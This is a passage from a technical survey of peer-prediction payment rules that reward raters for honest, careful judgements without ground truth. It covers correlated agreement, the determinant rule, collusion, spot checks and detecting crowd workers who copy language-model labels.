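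In the running example, where 90% of items are good and raters are right 80% of the time, two honest raters match on the same item 68% of the time. Each says "good" 74% of the time, so on different items they match 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time, and each earns 0.68 - 0.615 = 0.065 points on average. If both always say "good", they match every time on the same item and on different ones, so each earns 1 - 1 = 0. Raters who toss coins also earn 0 on average, even if the coins come up "good" 74% of the time, because their reports match equally often on the same item and on different ones.

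The rule also solves the problem of the rater who sees "bad" but expects the colleague to say "good". The organiser uses each report once to look for a match and once to work out a deduction, and a report of "good" is expensive in the second role because it matches 74% of a colleague's reports on other items. The average effect of a single report, when the colleague is honest, is:

| | Rater reports "good" | Rater reports "bad" |
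|---|---|---|
| Rater saw "good" | 0.784 - 0.74 = 0.044 | 0.216 - 0.26 = -0.044 |
| Rater saw "bad" | 0.615 - 0.74 = -0.125 | 0.385 - 0.26 = 0.125 |

The organiser doesn't need to know any of these probabilities, because the deduction comes from the reports themselves.

Effort pays for a similar reason. If the rater is right with probability p, the colleague with probability q, and a share g of the items is good, the rater's average pay per item is

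2 × (2p - 1) × (2q - 1) × g × (1 - g)

Someone who guesses has p = 0.5 and earns nothing. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises a rater's earnings by the same amount, and that amount is larger if the colleague is accurate too. If looking at an item costs a rater ten cents' worth of effort, each payment point has to be worth about $1.54 to cover that. To avoid negative payments, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment, which brings an honest rater's average to about $1.64. The single-question rule of Miller and colleagues cost about $5.80 in the same situation. But the incentive is still weak when one answer is rare. If 99% of items are good, honest raters earn only 0.007 points per item, so a point has to be worth $14.

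Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium as long as every rater is right more than half the time, even if some are better than others. If raters can't tell items apart before looking, no other equilibrium pays more. The only other way to earn as much is for everyone to look carefully and then report the opposite of what they saw, which people are unlikely to settle on.

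Everyone being lazy is still an equilibrium, though it pays nothing. An organiser can remove it by adding a few trusted raters who always work honestly. The organiser doesn't need to know who they are or pay more for matching them. In theory any number of them is enough, but if a colleague has only a 5% chance of being one and everyone else is lazy, looking at an item raises a rater's pay by only 0.003 points on average. A point would then have to be worth about $31 to cover the effort.

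### More than two answers

Paying only for exact matches can go wrong on a scale with several grades. Suppose two raters grade essays "poor", "weak" or "good", and honest grades would produce these frequencies:

| | Colleague: "poor" | Colleague: "weak" | Colleague: "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: "poor" | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Rater: "weak" | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Rater: "good" | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

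Raters say "poor" 20% of the time, "weak" 30% and "good" 50%. If their grades were unrelated, "poor" and "weak" would meet in a given cell with frequency 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Subtracting such products from the actual frequencies gives a table of how much more often each combination occurs than it would by chance:

| | "Poor" | "Weak" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Poor" | +0.04 | +0.03 | -0.07 |
| "Weak" | +0.03 | +0.04 | -0.07 |
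| "Good" | -0.07 | -0.07 | +0.14 |

If only exact matches earn points, honest raters get the sum of the diagonal, 0.22. If both raters instead report "weak" whenever they think "poor" or "weak", they also get the two entries of 0.03, for a total of 0.28, so they have an incentive to merge the two grades.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) fixed this with the correlated agreement rule. It works like Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but two reports count as a match whenever their entry in the second table is positive. "Poor" and "weak" therefore match each other, and honest raters earn 0.28. No strategy earns more, because each combination of signals counts either fully or not at all, and honest reports count all the positive entries and none of the negative ones. A rater who ignores the items earns zero, because every row and column of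 the table sums to zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call such a rule informed truthful if raters can never earn more than they would by all being honest, and earn strictly less if anyone ignores the items. A strongly truthful rule pays strictly more for honesty than for anything else except a shared relabelling, such as everyone swapping "good" and "bad". In the example, the correlated agreement rule is only informed truthful, because blurring "poor" and "weak" earns 0.28, the same as honesty. Shnayder and colleagues proved that for a table with this pattern, no bonus-and-deduction rule is strongly truthful, however it scores pairs of reports, even if the organiser knows every number in the table.

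The rule uses only the signs in the table. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, state that it makes honesty strictly better for a rater whose colleague is honest exactly when no two rows and no two columns have the same pattern of signs. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the rows for "poor" and "weak" have the same pattern.

Shnayder and colleagues checked how often these problems arise, using 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 online courses. Exact matching is safe if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely. This held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with four or five, because neighbouring grades tend to go together. The correlated agreement rule was strongly truthful, apart from some possible relabellings, for about half the questions. The researchers had to assume that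 students gave roughly the grades they thought were right.

An organiser who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. The method splits the items into two halves and uses the signs from each half to score the other, so that nobody's report affects the table used to score it. Raters could try to distort the table, but even if they could choose it freely, they would earn no more than honest raters do with the correct one. The drawback is the amount of data. For n possible answers, the number of items needed to keep the gain from lying below ε, with probability 1 - δ, grows as

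n³ × log(1/δ) / ε²

With five grades, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is about 37,000 items before constants.

### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that many of these rules follow from one idea, which is to pay raters for how much their reports reveal about their colleagues' reports. The standard measure is Shannon's mutual information:

sum over all pairs of reports of joint frequency × log(joint frequency / product of the separate frequencies)

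The mutual information between two raters' reports is zero when the reports are unrelated. A rater cannot increase it by altering a report without looking at the item again, a property called the data processing inequality. Merging grades, adding random errors and always saying "good" can only lower it or leave it unchanged. A rater paid this way does best by being honest, whatever rule the other rater uses to turn signals into reports.

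Mutual information depends on the true frequencies, but the organiser has only a sample. No formula applied to a fixed number of items gives the right value on average. The obvious estimate, which plugs in the observed frequencies, is too high on average because some patterns arise by chance. In the running example, the true value for honest raters is 0.0135 with natural logarithms. Over 100 items, two raters who toss coins would appear to share about 0.005, so the organiser would pay them even though their ratings are unrelated.

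*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) treats the choice of payment formula as a machine-learning problem. A program learns from the reports how to score each pair of answers, and the incentives are nearly right if it learns well enough. The method also works for measurements on a continuous scale, where two raters almost never give the same number.

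### The determinant rule

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that an organiser can estimate correctly on average from a small number of items. It is the square of the determinant of the table of joint frequencies. For two answers, the determinant is the product of the two frequencies of agreement minus the product of the two frequencies of disagreement:

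0.58 × 0.10 - 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0324

If a rater always says "good", one row of the table is zero, and so is the determinant. Any other way of altering reports multiplies the determinant by a number between -1 and 1. For example, a rater who says "good" half the time after seeing "bad" multiplies it by 0.5, which cuts the squared determinant to a quarter. The average values under the three measures are:

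| | Honest | "Good" half the time after seeing "bad" | Always "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.065 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.0135 | 0.0056 | 0 |
| Squared determinant | 0.00105 | 0.00026 | 0 |

To calculate the payment, the organiser splits the items into two halves, counts how often each pair of reports occurs in each half, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. The halves are independent, so the average of the product is proportional to the squared determinant. With n possible answers, each half needs at least n items, because a table built from fewer items always has a determinant of zero.

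Kong proved that this rule is dominantly truthful, meaning that honesty is a best choice whatever strategy the colleagues use, as long as each rater uses the same strategy on every item. It can also penalise behaviour that the correlated agreement rule does not. In the essay example, merging "poor" and "weak" lowers the determinant from 0.0007 to zero. But the square of 0.0007 is less than a thousandth of the highest squared determinant possible with three answers, so the organiser would have to multiply it enormously to motivate anyone.

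The rule can also miss real information. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) gives an example with three equally common answers, which could be "yes", "no" and "unsure". When one rater says "yes", the colleague says "yes" half the time, "no" a sixth of the time and "unsure" a third of the time. When the rater says "no", the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are swapped. When the rater says "unsure", the colleague is equally likely to give any of the three answers, so the "unsure" row of the table is the average of the other two. This makes the determinant zero, and careful raters earn no more on average than lazy ones.

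### How many items these guarantees require

The later paper shows that such weaknesses are partly unavoidable. It considers rules that, for every possible table of frequencies, pay zero on average for unrelated reports and never reward a rater for garbling. With n possible answers, any such rule needs at least 2n items unless it always pays zero, and the determinant rule uses that minimum. On a five-point scale, both raters must judge at least ten of the same items.

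If two raters use scales of different sizes, such as one to five stars and a thumbs up or down, the rater with the longer scale must always earn zero on average, however many items there are. Kong also describes a rule that needs only four items for scales of any size. It pays an estimate of the sum of the squared entries in the table of agreement beyond chance. The rule protects against raters who relabel their answers or ignore the items, but not against every way of garbling a report.

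Aznag and colleagues worked out exactly which rules are possible when raters choose between two answers. No rule is possible with three items or fewer, and with four or five the determinant rule is the only one, apart from changes of scale. With six, there are others, including one that pays slightly more when a rater's answers are lopsided.

Four items are enough to make the average right, but individual payments vary wildly. In the running example, two honest raters who judge four items earn nothing about 97% of the time under Kong's original formula. They gain a point 1.6% of the time and lose one 1.2% of the time. Part of this variation comes from how the items happen to fall into halves. Aznag and colleagues removed it by averaging over every possible order, and proved that no other estimate from the same number of items varies less. For four items, their version comes down to a short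 list of payments:

| Pairs of reports on the four items | Payment |
|---|---|
| Both say "good" on two items and both say "bad" on two | 8/3 |
| They give opposite answers on all four, two each way | 8/3 |
| One item for each of the four possible combinations | -4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

This lowers the standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.48 on the same scale, but an honest rater's average payment is only 0.017. It would take more than 800 batches of four items for the standard error to fall to the size of that average. With 100 items in one batch, the standard deviation is still about 1.4 times the average payment. On the same 100 items, Dasgupta and Ghosh's measure of agreement has a standard deviation of about two thirds of the average payment if the organiser compares every pair of different items. The determinant rule therefore seems a poor choice for a two-answer question unless its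 stronger guarantee matters.

An organiser can save work by stopping as soon as the payment is certain. In the four-item version, if the first three items all produce the same pair of reports, the payment will be zero whatever happens on the fourth. Aznag and colleagues run the four-item version three quarters of the time and the five-item version otherwise, stopping early in both when they can. This takes at most four items on average, and the payment varies less than it would if they always used the four-item version.

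They also designed rules with no fixed number of items, which can detect any relationship between two raters' reports. One version needs only three items on average, but raters can exploit it. It sometimes keeps asking a rater for more reports until one matches their first, and it pays more the longer this takes, so a patient rater can earn as much as they like by avoiding that answer. Another version doesn't pay for delay, but the average number of items it needs is one more than the number of possible answers.

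### One strategy and similar items

Most of these proofs assume that raters turn signals into reports in the same way on every item. For the agreement rules, the organiser can make this assumption reasonable by choosing the items for matches and deductions at random and keeping the choice secret. A rater who knew the choice could say "good" on the item for the match and "bad" on the item for the deduction. Against an honest colleague, that would earn an average of 0.74 - 0.26 = 0.48 points without looking at either item, more than seven times the average for honest rating.

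Even with secrecy, raters can read all their items before reporting on any of them. A student grading ten essays might decide to fail exactly two, whatever their quality. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proved that under the determinant rule, honesty is still a best response for a rater who could use such strategies, provided the rater's colleagues treat each item separately. If the colleagues' reports on one item also depend on the other items, honesty may no longer be the best choice.

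The items also have to look alike before anyone examines them. Suppose half the items come from a folder where 90% are good and half from one where only 10% are. Honest raters match 68% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items from the combined pool, so they earn the difference, 0.18. If they instead say "good" for everything in the first folder and "bad" for everything in the second, they always match on the same item and earn 0.5. The organiser can remove this shortcut by drawing the items for each comparison from one folder, but raters may share others that the organiser doesn't know about.

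*The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes a rule that pays raters only for matching. Each rater needs to judge only one item, although the organiser still needs many similar items in total. The rule divides the reward for a match by the square root of how often pairs of raters agree on that answer. In the running example, pairs agree on "good" 58% of the time and on "bad" 10% of the time, so a match on "good" pays 1.31 and a match on "bad" pays 3.16. Honest raters average 1.08. If everyone always says "bad", pairs agree on it every time and a match pays only 1, so lying earns less than honesty.

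### Correcting for a noisy reference answer

Liu, Wang and Chen took another approach, called surrogate scoring rules. If the organiser knew the truth about an item, a proper scoring rule would pay raters correctly for judging it. The organiser has only another rater's report, which is sometimes wrong, but can adjust the score so that the errors cancel on average.

Let S(good) and S(bad) be the scores a rater's forecast would earn if the item were really good or really bad. Let a be the probability that the colleague calls a good item "bad", and b the probability that the colleague calls a bad item "good". The payments are:

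if the colleague says "good": ((1 - b) × S(good) - a × S(bad)) / (1 - a - b)

if the colleague says "bad": ((1 - a) × S(bad) - b × S(good)) / (1 - a - b)

Suppose a rater has seen "bad" in the running example and correctly puts the probability that the item is good at 0.69. Under the quadratic rule, this forecast would earn 0.81 if the item is good and 0.04 if it is bad. With a = b = 0.2, the adjusted payments are 1.07 if the colleague says "good" and -0.21 if the colleague says "bad". If the item is good, the colleague says so 80% of the time. The average payment is then 0.8 × 1.07 - 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.81, the same as if the organiser had known the truth.

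The organiser can estimate the error rates from many items that three raters have judged. In the running example, a given rater says "good" on 74% of items, a given pair both say it on 58%, and all three say it on 46%. The organiser can use these three figures to solve for three unknowns, the share of good items and the two error rates. A second solution swaps "good" and "bad", so the organiser must also assume that raters are right more often than wrong.

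This approach rewards a rater for predicting the truth instead of a colleague's opinion, but it depends more on raters making independent errors. Dividing by 1 - a - b also magnifies chance variation when colleagues are unreliable. If they are right only 55% of the time, the adjusted payments are ten times as far apart as the original scores.

### When average pay is not what matters

The rules so far reward honesty on average, which is enough for raters who want to earn as much as possible over many tasks. It may not be enough for a student who only needs to pass, or a worker who gets a bonus for scoring above a certain level.

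Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show how the correlated agreement rule can fail such people. Suppose two raters judge two items, and the organiser uses each item once for a match and once for a deduction. The lowest score is -1, which a rater gets by giving different answers on the two items and disagreeing with the colleague on both. In the running example, an honest rater gets this score about 5% of the time, while someone who always says "good" never does. A student who fails only with the lowest score is therefore safer saying "good" without looking at the items.

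They therefore ask for stochastically dominant truthfulness, which means that honesty must give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones. None of the existing rules they examined had this property without strong assumptions about the raters' signals.

A simple remedy is the one-prize lottery that Miller and colleagues suggested for cautious raters. It converts a score between -1 and 1 into a chance of winning between 0% and 100%. In the running example, an honest rater wins about 53% of the time and one who always says "good" wins 50%. Because the only outcomes are winning and losing, raters can only aim to improve their chance of winning. But a single draw discards most of the information from many items. For output agreement over 100 items, it makes the score ten times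 less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Splitting the items into K groups and holding a lottery for each raises this sensitivity by a factor of √K.

Zhang and colleagues also designed enforced agreement, a rule for two-answer questions that doesn't need a lottery. The organiser sets a quota, such as 74 reports of "good" and 26 of "bad". If a rater says "good" 80 times, the organiser randomly picks six of those reports and changes them to "bad", then pays the rater for each match with another rater.

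Suppose a rater has seen "good" on 80 items and "bad" on 20, and the quota is 74 "good" and 26 "bad". If the rater reports honestly, the organiser changes six of the "good" reports to "bad", and the rater can expect 67 matches. If the rater says "good" every time, the organiser changes 26 reports chosen from all 100. Many items that looked bad then count as "good", and the expected number of matches falls to 62. Lying changes only which items count as "good" or "bad", not how many, and honest reporting gives each item its best chance of a match. Zhang and colleagues proved that this makes honesty stochastically dominant for any quota, provided that a colleague is more likely to report an answer when the rater has seen it. The proof doesn't extend to three or more possible answers, where some relabellings can give a better chance of certain scores.

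The rule was tested in simulations based on real labels of whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Fifty simulated raters each judged 50 of 500 items, with five raters per item. The organiser paid a fixed bonus to raters who scored above the 75th percentile. Enforced agreement achieved a given level of effort at the lowest cost of all the rules compared, and its advantage grew as the target effort rose. The simulated raters always chose the effort that paid them best, which real people may not do.

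### Paying for rankings

Simple agreement works much better for rankings than for grades. Chen and colleagues pay two raters by comparing their rankings one pair of items at a time. Each rater gains a point for every pair the two put in the same order and loses a point for every pair they put in opposite orders. If one rater ranks four essays A, B, C, D and the other ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so each earns 4 points. The number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders is called the Kendall tau distance.

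Output agreement fails in the running example because even a rater who has seen "bad" is more likely to match a colleague by answering "good". Asking raters to compare two essays avoids this problem if nothing distinguishes the essays beforehand. Each essay is then equally likely to be the better one, so even weak evidence in favor of one makes a colleague more likely to prefer it too. If each rater puts a pair in the right order 80% of the time, two honest raters agree 68% of the time, while a rater who reports the opposite of what they think agrees with an honest one only 32% of the time.

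Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is stochastically dominant under this rule. Their proof starts from any false ranking and repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order until the ranking is honest. Each swap changes the order of only one pair and improves the rater's chance of reaching any given score. The result holds even when raters differ in accuracy or have detailed opinions that the ranking leaves out. It also covers reports that name only the best few items or sort items into tiers of fixed sizes.

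The raters could still collude by ranking everything alphabetically. The organiser can make this harder by removing names and showing each rater the items in a different random order. If the raters then have no shared way to tell items apart except by quality, they earn strictly more when they all rank honestly than under any other arrangement, except one in which they all reverse their rankings.

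In simulations with 25 raters, 30 items and 600 trials, honest rankings were more likely than random ones to reach any given score. Chen and colleagues also tested real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. These usually scored higher than random rankings, but they were not more likely to reach every threshold. The sushi data are a harder test because the theory assumes that no item is a favourite beforehand, and some kinds of sushi are well-known favourites.

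The rule can pay only for pairs of items that two raters have both ranked. When raters see different sets of items, the organiser compares each rater with another chosen at random, using the pairs they share. In a class of 200 where each student ranks five random essays, two students have about a 0.5% chance of sharing a pair, so the lecturer would have to give groups of students overlapping sets.

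## Collusion, shortcuts and spot checks

The multi-task rules stop raters from gaining by always giving the same answer, but raters can still coordinate on something easier to see than quality. Suppose half the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and every rater reports "good" for long essays and "bad" for short ones. Two raters then always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's agreement rule gives each of them 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 points. In the running example, where 90% of items are good and raters are right 80% of the time, honest raters get 0.065 points.

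The other multi-task rules have the same problem. They pay raters for how much their reports reveal about one another, and two reports of length reveal everything about each other:

| Average value | Honest judgements of quality | Everyone reports length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | 0.0135 | 0.69 |
| Squared determinant | 0.00105 | 0.0625 |

A rater who reports the essays' length earns nothing on average if the other raters are honest. But if the others report length, a rater who reads the essays carefully earns nothing either.

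### Why the organiser can't tell quality from length

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, built a general argument on this problem. The paper's subtitle is "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". The first half of the argument has three premises:

1. Raters can see several things about an item. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, while its length, formatting and grammar are obvious at a glance.
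2. The organiser doesn't know in advance what statistical pattern honest reports of quality would have.
3. Payments depend only on the raters' reports.

Suppose a rule pays more for reports with one pattern than for reports with another. If quality has the low-paying pattern and length the high-paying one, all the raters earn more by reporting length. If the two patterns pay the same, raters still prefer length because it saves them work. So for every rule that fits the premises, there are situations in which all raters are better off ignoring quality.

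The theorem doesn't show that this happens with every set of items. Honesty can still be an equilibrium. It may even pay best if raters agree much more about quality than about features that take little effort to check, but an organiser who counted on this would be relying on luck.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An organiser can remove names and standardise fonts, but can't hide how long an essay is. The more promising replies drop one of the other two premises. Spot checks drop the third by adding a trusted judgement.

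### Paying for what the cheap features leave out

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) drop the second premise in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*. One of their example questions is which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert paid for matching other people will say Florida too. But the expert knows both the correct answer, which the others don't know, and what the others will say.

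Kong and Schoenebeck assume that raters who put in more effort generally also know what those who put in less would think. A careful reader of an essay, for example, knows what someone who skimmed it would think. They let raters report the judgements that take little effort alongside the one that takes more. The organiser pays for each separately, and pays for a judgement of quality only to the extent that it adds information to the easier judgements.

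In an example about grading essays, graders always judge length correctly, judge the writing correctly 90% of the time and judge quality correctly 70% of the time. Good writing and good quality usually go together. If the organiser pays for total mutual information, a grader who judges only length and writing earns 0.919, and one who also judges quality earns 0.931, about 1% more. If the organiser pays only for information about quality that length and writing don't provide, the first grader earns 0.0041 and the second earns 0.0115, 2.8 times as much. The organiser can then multiply these payments until they cover the effort of judging quality.

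The same idea works with agreement rules if the organiser compares only items that share the easily checked feature. Among long essays, raters who grade by length alone say "good" every time and earn nothing, while honest raters still earn 0.065.

However, the organiser must know which easy-to-judge features raters might use, or collect enough reports to work them out. Careful reading may also add very little information beyond those features. In the essay example, the cheapest working scheme weights quality about 760 times as heavily as writing, which would also magnify chance variation. At least two graders must find careful reading worthwhile, because each needs the other for comparison.

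### Top marks for everyone

A simpler way for students to agree is to give everything top marks. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes this happening on CrowdGrader, a peer-grading website that gave students credit for being close to the consensus. In one class of 83 students, the share who gave top marks to everything they graded rose to 60% by the 13th assignment. These students got high marks for their homework and full credit for grading accurately, without reading anything. Students who graded carefully lost credit for disagreeing, and some of them started doing the same.

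A multi-task rule would have given no reward for this, because the graders gave the same answer every time. Asking for rankings would also have prevented it, since only one submission can come first. The site originally used rankings, but students disliked them so much that the developers switched to grades.

Colluders can defeat a multi-task rule by agreeing on a code, such as a formula that turns the letters in a file into a grade. Gao and colleagues point out that such a formula can produce evenly spread grades for any set of items, so raters always have some feature they can use to coordinate with little effort. De Alfaro and colleagues consider this implausible in a classroom, both because they had never seen it happen and because the students who got low grades from the formula would object. Paid labellers have less reason to object, since they don't care which picture gets which label.

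A person with several accounts can coordinate their ratings without anyone else's consent. Suppose one person controls a share s of the accounts, and the organiser compares each account with another chosen at random. Under the agreement rule, a private code that splits the items evenly earns 0.5 points when both accounts belong to that person and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.5 × s. Honest rating earns 0.065, so the code earns more once the person controls more than 13% of the accounts. The threshold is lower if reading takes effort. The same calculation applies to a group of colluders.

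Drawing partners from a large crowd makes collusion harder. In a crowd of 1,000, colluders need 130 accounts to reach 13%. If the organiser compares raters only within a fixed group of five, two accounts are enough, because each has a one in four chance of being compared with the other.

Most proofs that honesty is a rater's best strategy consider only one rater deviating alone, so they don't rule out collusion. This is also true of the theorems about language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

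### Workers who paste in a model's labels

Crowd workers who paste in labels from the same language model will tend to agree with one another even if they have never been in contact. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. Programs that detect machine-written text can't help with multiple-choice questions, because there is no text to examine.

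Their method resembles Kong and Schoenebeck's. The organiser has a language model label the questions, groups them by its labels, and applies the correlated agreement rule within each group. Suppose the model calls half of a set of comments toxic. Without the grouping, two workers who copy it earn 0.5 points each. With the grouping, they both say "toxic" for every comment in the toxic group, so the reward for agreeing on the same comment and the deduction for agreeing on different ones cancel out. People who notice things the model missed will still agree more often on the same comment than on different ones, so they still earn points.

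The experiments used two collections of human labels. One has 3,459 social media comments, each rated by five workers for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other has 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, with preferences from two ordinary labellers and two experts for each pair. Simulated cheaters replaced some of the workers. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% gave the most common answer nine times out of ten.

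The table shows how well each method separated the remaining workers from the cheaters. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Correlated agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
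| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Grouping by the model's labels helped only slightly on the first three tasks but a lot on preferences, especially with difficult mixes of cheaters. In the worst tenth of trials, the ordinary correlated agreement rule scored 0.43 or less, so it rated cheaters above real workers more often than not. The same cutoff for the new method was 0.77. The organiser usually needed the model's labels for only half the questions to beat the ordinary rule.

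The method's strongest guarantee requires that, once the organiser knows the model's label, a cheater's label gives no further information about anyone else's answer. This was false in the tests, because separate runs of the same model remained correlated. A weaker condition is that, within each group, agreement beyond chance is higher between two people than between a person and a model or between two runs of the model. This generally held when the organiser used the same model as the cheaters. It is enough to catch workers who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly, but not workers who combine their own opinion with the model's, for example by answering "toxic" if that is either their own opinion or the model's label.

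When the organiser and the cheaters used different models, much of the cheaters' agreement often remained. An organiser who doesn't know which model the cheaters use can score each worker against several candidate models and keep the lowest score. If there are few cheaters, or each uses a different model, they stand out anyway and Dawid-Skene works well.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method could reward the wrong kind of agreement if models become much better than people at the task. The five models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old. If a newer model predicted people's answers almost perfectly, honest workers would have little left to agree on within each group, and their scores would fall towards zero too.

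### How many items to check

Steinhardt and colleagues used trusted ratings to choose between groups of raters. In a spot check, an expert's rating gives each rater a reason to be careful.

Suppose careful rating costs a rater 1 unit of effort per item. The organiser pays a bonus of 20 for matching the expert on a checked item and a flat amount for unchecked ones. Good and bad items are equally common, so a careless rater matches the expert half the time and a careful one 80% of the time. If the organiser checks a share p of the items, being careful raises the average bonus by

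p × 20 × (0.8 - 0.5) = 6p

Taking care is worth its cost of 1 only if the organiser checks at least one item in six (p ≥ 1/6). In general, the minimum share of items to check is the cost of care divided by the product of the bonus and the increase in the chance of a match. Raising the bonus to 40 would halve the number of checks needed.

The calculation doesn't depend on what other raters do, so being careful is the best choice even if everyone else reports length. No peer-prediction rule can guarantee this. The organiser can also choose which items to check after the ratings are in. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017) point out in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* that workers can sometimes identify hidden test questions by comparing which items they have in common. This doesn't help them if the organiser hasn't chosen the items yet.

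Simple matching fails when one answer is much more common than the others. In the running example, a rater who always says "good" matches a perfect expert 90% of the time and a careful rater only 80%, so no amount of checking makes care worthwhile. The organiser can fix this by adding the deduction from Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, as Gao and colleagues do. The rater then loses 20 if their report on one item matches the expert's judgement of a different one. Care is now worth 20 × (0.8 - 0.692) = 2.16 per checked item, so the organiser has to check 46% of items.

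Before CrowdGrader let instructors add their own grades, 24.3% of students gave top marks to everything they graded. In classes that used the new option, 11.3% did. Of the submissions that students gave the top mark, 73% received an instructor grade within 10% of it, so many of these marks were deserved. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that collusion had effectively ceased. The drop is large, but instructors chose whether to use the option, and their classes may have differed in other ways.

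### Checking some reports more often than others

An organiser can save work by checking reports that give the easy guess less often. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, studied a rule that pays students only when the organiser checks their report and it matches a teaching assistant's. In one of their examples, 80% of essays are good, students and assistants are right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading an essay. An organiser who checks all reports at the same rate then has to check 50% of them.

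The best rule instead checks about 10% of "good" reports and 29% of "bad" ones. A student who always says "good" without reading has a 74% chance of matching the assistant but is rarely checked, and earns 25 × 0.10 × 0.74 = 1.9 on average. A student who always says "bad" is checked more often but has only a 26% chance of matching, and also earns 25 × 0.29 × 0.26 = 1.9. A careful student earns 2.9, or 1.9 after subtracting the effort. Careful grading therefore leaves a student as well off as either guess, and a slightly higher reward makes it the better choice.

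With three students per essay, assistants have to grade 18% of the essays instead of 50%. With ten students, they have to grade just under 24%, because a "bad" report is more likely to appear among ten than among three.

The organiser must sometimes ignore a grade that an assistant has already given. If one student says "bad" and the assistant grades the essay, the organiser could also check the students who said "good" without any extra grading. But this would make "good" a more profitable guess, and Zarkoob and colleagues proved that preventing it would require more checking overall. The method works only when there are two possible grades and the organiser knows how common each is.

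Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, apply a similar idea to people who report their own scores, for example on an exam taken at home. Scores run from 0 to 1. The organiser sets a cutoff and gives anyone who claims less than that the cutoff score, with no questions asked. For higher claims, the probability of an audit is

(claim - cutoff) / (claim + largest penalty)

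Liars who are caught lose their score and incur the penalty. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no penalty beyond losing the score, someone who claims 0.8 is audited with probability 0.375. If the claim is false, their average score is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, and every other false claim above the cutoff also averages 0.5. Honest people get their true score or the cutoff, whichever is higher, so nobody gains by lying.

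If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule audits about 15% of people and inflates the average score by 0.125. A lower cutoff reduces inflation but requires more audits. Meir and colleagues proved that no rule can improve on this trade-off if honesty must always be a best choice, honest people must never lose out, and penalties can't be any larger. The proof assumes that an audit reveals the true score exactly. If people have good and bad days, honest claims can look false. The rules Meir and colleagues suggest for that case may not be the best possible.

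### Letting raters check one another

If the organiser checks a fixed share of items, the organiser's work grows with the size of the class. De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this by arranging students in a tree with the instructor at the top, where everyone does the same job of grading submissions. Each student grades one submission that the person above them also grades, and the student's credit for grading depends on how close the two grades are. If everyone supervises five people, the instructor grades five submissions and the next three levels supervise the rest of a class of 780. Another level would bring the class to 3,905 with no extra work for the instructor.

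The top students have to be careful because the instructor will check them. The students below know this, so they have to be careful too, and so on down the tree. In the 2017 paper, de Alfaro and colleagues proved that the incentive doesn't weaken further down, provided workers know their level in advance and enough of them can do the job well.

But students are less reliable than experts, so the reward has to be larger. If supervisors are right 80% of the time and good and bad items are equally common, a careful student matches the supervisor 68% of the time and a guesser 50%. A student who grades five essays, without knowing which one the supervisor shares, gains only 0.18 / 5 = 0.036 matches per essay by being careful. To make up for an effort of 1 per essay, the bonus has to be about 28 instead of 20. Students may also find it unfair that they can lose marks because of a careless supervisor.

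### When to combine checks with peer prediction

Gao and colleagues also argue that using peer prediction on the unchecked items can increase the number of spot checks an organiser needs. The bonus only has to outweigh the effort of being careful when raters get a flat payment for unchecked items, but with peer prediction it also has to outweigh what they could earn by agreeing on a shortcut.

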